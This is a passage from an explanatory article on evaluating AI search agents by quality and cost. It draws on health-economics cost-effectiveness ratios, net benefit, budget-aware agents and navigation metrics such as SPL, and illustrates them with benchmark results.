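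A quality-cost frontier measured in dollars also changes when prices change. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on scientific research tasks, calculates every agent's cost from the same frozen price list and recalculates all the costs if the list is updated. This makes the comparison between agents fair, but a buyer still needs current prices.

An agent can cost more in total when it uses a model with a lower price per token. Bragg and colleagues found that two models cost 3 to 25 times less per token than stronger ones, yet a standard agent using them cost twice as much to run because they took more steps or got stuck in loops.

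The cost on the chart also has to match how people will use the system. The 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues gives the example of NovelQA, a benchmark that presents all its questions about a novel together, so a model needs to read the book only once. In that setup, retrieving relevant passages costs half as much as giving the model the whole book. When users ask their questions one at a time, retrieval costs less than a twentieth as much, so a developer who relied on the benchmark's costs would badly underestimate how much retrieval saves.

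### Mixing two agents

Both papers by Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter frontier, which also excludes any agent that a mixture of two others would beat. If a company splits its questions at random between two agents, its average quality and cost fall on the straight line between them. The 2025 leaderboard also lets the frontier start at zero quality and zero cost, since anyone can choose not to use an agent. On Mind-ParaWorld, this rule leaves only three of the eight agents: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-32B and MindWatcher.

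Kimi K2 is one of those that drop out.

| Choice | Pass rate (%) | Search calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 18.35 | 1.92 |
| Kimi K2 | 20.71 | 3.16 |
| MindWatcher for 18% of questions, Qwen3-32B for the rest | 22.0 | 3.16 |
| MindWatcher | 38.56 | 8.72 |

No single agent scores higher than Kimi K2 with fewer calls, so Kimi K2 is on the ordinary frontier. But it lies below the line joining Qwen3-32B and MindWatcher, and a mixture of those two agents scores 1.3 points more with the same number of calls. With 1,608 questions, that gap is about one standard error, so a repeat of the test could put Kimi K2 on the line or slightly above it.

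A company may be able to run only one agent, or may not want to mix agents because some customers would randomly get much better service than others. If such a company can use at most 3.5 calls per question, Kimi K2 is the best of the twelve agents.

### Equal budgets and gain curves

An evaluator can see how agents do with more or less searching by testing them all at the same set of budgets and comparing their gain curves. A single point per agent doesn't show this. An agent whose curve is higher throughout is the better choice at any of the budgets tested. If the curves cross, as they did for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice depends on the budget.

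Giving agents equal budgets is harder than it sounds. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, researchers at Google and two universities set separate limits on searches and page visits, then added up what the agent actually spent on tokens and tool calls in each run. These are their results on BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Searches made | Accuracy (%) | Cost per question (cents) |
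|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 5.2 |
| Standard | 30 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Standard | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 6.8 |

The standard agent's tool-call limit rose tenfold, but its number of searches less than doubled. It often stopped because it judged that it had an answer or was stuck, and it had no information about how much of its budget remained. Budget Tracker adds a short note after each tool result that lists how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. With this note and a limit of 10 calls, the agent matched the accuracy of the standard agent with a limit of 100 and cost 31 percent less.

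With the same limit of 10, the agent with Budget Tracker cost 31 percent more than the standard agent, so equal limits did not produce equal costs. The differences in accuracy are also small, given that the standard agent's score of 12.6 percent varied by about 1.2 points over three runs. The results with a limit of 100 are better evidence for Budget Tracker, which raised accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 points.

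The same researchers built a fuller system called BATS, which plans its searches around the budget and checks each proposed answer against the clues in the question. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS scored 24.6 percent on BrowseComp, compared with 12.6 percent for the standard agent. But the standard agent stopped after about 14 searches, while BATS kept starting new attempts with its remaining budget. When BATS stopped at its first verified answer, it scored 18.7 percent.

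In a fairer test, the researchers let the rival method keep making attempts until its budget ran out, then took its most common answer. BATS was still more accurate at every budget on a sample of 200 questions, and also when they compared the methods by cost. Evaluators who give agents equal budgets should therefore report whether the agents knew their budget and what happened to any unused budget.

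Gain curves are also expensive to measure. The 2025 leaderboard by Kapoor and colleagues took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000, and they left out Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because it would have cost about $20,000. Repeating every run at five budgets would multiply the cost. Forcing an agent to answer at several points in one long run is cheaper, but an agent told it has only ten searches may plan them differently from one cut off after its tenth.

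### The price of one more correct answer

Health economists often have to compare a new treatment that works better with an old one that costs less. They look at the differences between the two:

incremental ratio = extra quality / extra cost

For a move from Qwen3-32B to MindWatcher, the averages that Chen and colleagues published for Mind-ParaWorld give

(38.56 − 18.35) / (8.72 − 1.92) = 20.21 / 6.80 ≈ 3.0 points per extra call

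Health economists usually invert this ratio. MindWatcher needs about 34 extra calls for each extra correct answer, so it is the better choice when a correct answer is worth more than that. Qwen3-32B did better on the ordinary ratio because that ratio also counts the easy answers that either agent would have found.

At half a cent per query, 34 calls cost 17 cents, excluding tokens, which made up most of the museum agent's bill. The figure of 34 is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 29 to 40 if the average numbers of calls are exact and the questions are independent.

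Comparing agents by their average cost and average quality is sound. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE ratios under second-order uncertainty*, show that the theory of cost-effectiveness supports dividing average cost by average effect, but not averaging the individual ratios. However, one overall figure can combine results from very different kinds of question.

| Facts the question requires | Extra accuracy with MindWatcher (points) | Extra calls | Extra calls per extra correct answer |
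|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 27.8 | 3.9 | 14 |
| 6 to 10 | 21.5 | 7.2 | 34 |
| 11 or more | 8.1 | 10.1 | 125 |

If a correct answer is worth 50 calls to a user, MindWatcher is the best choice for easy and medium questions and Qwen3-32B for hard ones. Choosing the agent by difficulty would save a lot of calls, provided the user can tell beforehand which questions are hard.

The incremental ratio can't show which agent is preferable when one has both higher quality and lower cost. In the BrowseComp-Plus experiment described earlier, GLM 5.1 was 36.1 points more accurate than gpt-oss-120b and typically made 19 fewer searches. Switching from gpt-oss-120b to GLM 5.1 gives a ratio of 36.1 / −19, or −1.9 points per search. Switching the other way gives −36.1 / 19, which is also −1.9, even though it lowers accuracy and adds searches.

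That choice needed no exchange rate anyway. GLM 5.1 beat the other five agents on both accuracy and number of searches, so it was the best choice however much or little a correct answer was worth. (Differences in token prices could still make another agent cheaper in dollars.)

*A Markov computer simulation model of the economics of neuromuscular blockade*, a study of treatments for lung failure, notes that when two options work equally well, calculating the cost per unit of added benefit means dividing by zero. Small random differences in quality can then make the ratio enormous or flip its sign.

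### Net benefit

Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, argue that confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios are often inappropriate, and propose an alternative that avoids ratios. The money version of their idea, applied to search agents, is

net benefit = value of a correct answer × accuracy − cost

The agent with the highest net benefit is the best choice at that value. Here are three of the Mind-ParaWorld agents, with everything measured in search calls.

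| Value of a correct answer | Qwen3-32B | Kimi K2 | MindWatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 calls | 1.8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 34 calls | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 50 calls | 7.3 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| 100 calls | 16.4 | 17.6 | 29.8 |

Kimi K2 beats Qwen3-32B only if a correct answer is worth more than about 53 calls, and it beats MindWatcher only if a correct answer is worth less than about 31. Both conditions can't hold at once, so one of the other two agents is always a better choice, however much a user values a correct answer. This is what Kimi K2's position below the line means in practice.

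An evaluator can also calculate net benefit for each question. *Cost effectiveness of a GP delivered medication review to reduce polypharmacy*, a trial in Irish primary care, does this for each patient by multiplying the health outcome by a threshold value and subtracting the cost. For a search agent, a correct answer after five calls would score the value of the answer minus five, and a failure after five calls would score −5. The score also works when an agent answers from memory without making any calls, because it doesn't require dividing by the number of calls. The evaluator can then average the scores and use ordinary statistics to compare two agents on the same questions.

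Choosing the value is difficult. Irish health economists generally use €20,000 to €45,000 for a year of life in full health, but search has no such convention, and the right figure for a tourist would be far off for a lawyer. The lung failure study therefore tests every value from zero to $100,000. An evaluator of search agents could similarly report which agent is best for each range of values.

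Net benefit can also include the harm from wrong answers. Suppose every failure on Mind-ParaWorld is a wrong answer that is as harmful as 14 wasted calls. MindWatcher gives fewer wrong answers, so it then becomes the better choice once a correct answer is worth about 20 calls, down from 34.

Multiplying a fixed value by F1 may overvalue partial answers, because a list with an F1 of 0.5 may be much less than half as useful as a perfect one.

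### Scores against a minimum effort

According to Ye and colleagues, who developed CARE-PO, a reasonable number of calls depends on how many the task needs and how many the user is willing to accept. Net benefit accounts for what the user is willing to accept. To account for what the task needs, an evaluator can compare an agent's effort with the least effort that would have been enough.

Researchers in robot navigation do this in simulated buildings, where a computer can calculate the shortest path to a goal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommend a measure called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

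SPL = (1/N) × the sum, over all N attempts, of success × shortest path / max(path taken, shortest path)

In SPL, success is 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. A robot that travels 20 meters to a goal 10 meters away scores 0.5. If it gives up after one meter, it scores 0, because the formula multiplies path efficiency by success. F1 per source can still reward an agent that stops early with a partial answer. No attempt can score above 1 on SPL, so a few very quick successes can't dominate the average.

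An attempt counts as a success only if the robot signals that it has finished, because Anderson and colleagues want to know whether it recognized that it had arrived. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still treats SPL as a key measure, and pairs it with the share of attempts in which the robot came close enough to the goal at any point. If that share is much higher than the success rate, the robot often reaches the goal but fails to stop there. For a search agent, the equivalent would be how often it had the right answer during the search and then abandoned it.

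SPL still sets a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency, since doubling the path length lowers the score as much as halving the success rate. An agent that answers 40 percent of questions correctly with the fewest possible searches would score 0.40. An agent that answers 70 percent correctly with twice as many searches would score 0.35, though most users would prefer the second agent. Abandoned questions score zero under SPL, but a quick, less accurate agent can still rank first.

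The larger obstacle is finding the minimum, because the web has no complete map as a simulated building does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar ratio for language-model agents, in which an oracle or a human expert must supply the shortest successful trajectory. An expert's search gives only an upper bound on the minimum, since a luckier query might have found the answer at once. The minimum also changes with the search engine and what the model already knows.

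*RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for service agents, accepts that nobody knows the true shortest interaction. It sets a reference level of tool calls and conversation turns for each task, and reduces the score of a success only for effort above that level:

score = success × a^(extra tool calls) × b^(extra turns)

The numbers *a* and *b* come from people's preferences between attempts. If *a* were 0.95 and *b* were 0.90, a successful attempt with two extra calls and one extra turn would score 0.81. A failed attempt scores zero, as in SPL.

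SPL can reward guessing even when the minimum number of calls is known. A Mind-ParaWorld question with seven required facts takes at least seven calls to research fully, but an agent that guessed the right answer after one call would still get a full SPL score, because the formula doesn't penalize effort below the minimum. An evaluator could also require the agent to find a certain share of the facts.

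Other measures look for waste inside a trajectory instead of comparing it with a minimum. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) judges each tool call by whether its marginal utility is positive, on tasks that an agent either passes or fails. Liu, Tan and colleagues measure the share of useful calls, but point out that an agent can get a perfect score while making more calls than necessary. If an agent opens ten museum pages to collect ten opening dates, every visit is useful, even if a single page lists all ten.

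### What to report

Each of these methods needs more than one number from the evaluator. The table lists the main numbers, with MindWatcher's results on Mind-ParaWorld as an example.

| What to report | MindWatcher on Mind-ParaWorld |
|---|---|
| Quality | 38.6 percent correct, with one attempt per question |
| Effort, in several units | 8.7 search calls; the main results tables give no tokens or money |
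| Coverage | 34.9 percent of the required facts |
| Budget | 32 turns |
| Stopping rule | The agent gives an answer or reaches the limit |
| Spread across questions | 56.7, 36.0 and 17.8 percent correct on easy, medium and hard questions |

The spread should cover effort as well as quality, and confidence intervals help with agents that are close to the frontier.

*DeepWideSearch*, the benchmark that asks agents to fill in tables, reports quality and cost separately. Its researchers ran each question four times. These results are for one search program, WebSailor, with three different models.

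| Model | Average F1 by cell (%) | Best F1 of four runs (%) | Searches | Pages visited | Tokens read (thousands) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 23.2 | 4.6 | 186 | $1.40 |
| GPT-5 | 26.0 | 35.7 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 18 | $0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.3 | 39.1 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 65 | $0.49 |

Reporting F1, dollars and searches separately lets readers make whichever comparison they need. Claude Sonnet 4 costs $1.04 more than GPT-5 and scores 6.9 F1 points higher, or about 15 cents per additional point. GPT-5 has a higher average F1 than Gemini and costs less, but Gemini made fewer searches, so it would stay on a frontier that compared F1 with searches instead of dollars. Getting the best-of-four score with Claude Sonnet 4 requires four runs, which cost $5.60, and the user would still have to recognize the best table.

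*DeepWideSearch* also tests models without tools, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an F1 of 32.1 percent that way. That is less than a point below the best agent and higher than Gemini's own score with WebSailor, partly because Gemini often made mistakes as an agent, such as producing invalid tables. Without this baseline, a reader would assume that most of the agents' F1 came from searching.

Separate figures also make errors easier to spot. Two agents that use Gemini 2.5 Pro have identical token counts in the cost table, but one cost about 20 cents per question and the other about 49. Tool fees might explain the difference, or someone may have copied a row by mistake. Retries are also worth checking, because OWL, an agent running on GPT-5, cost an average of $2.75 per question but more than $6.80 when it had to repeat failed steps.
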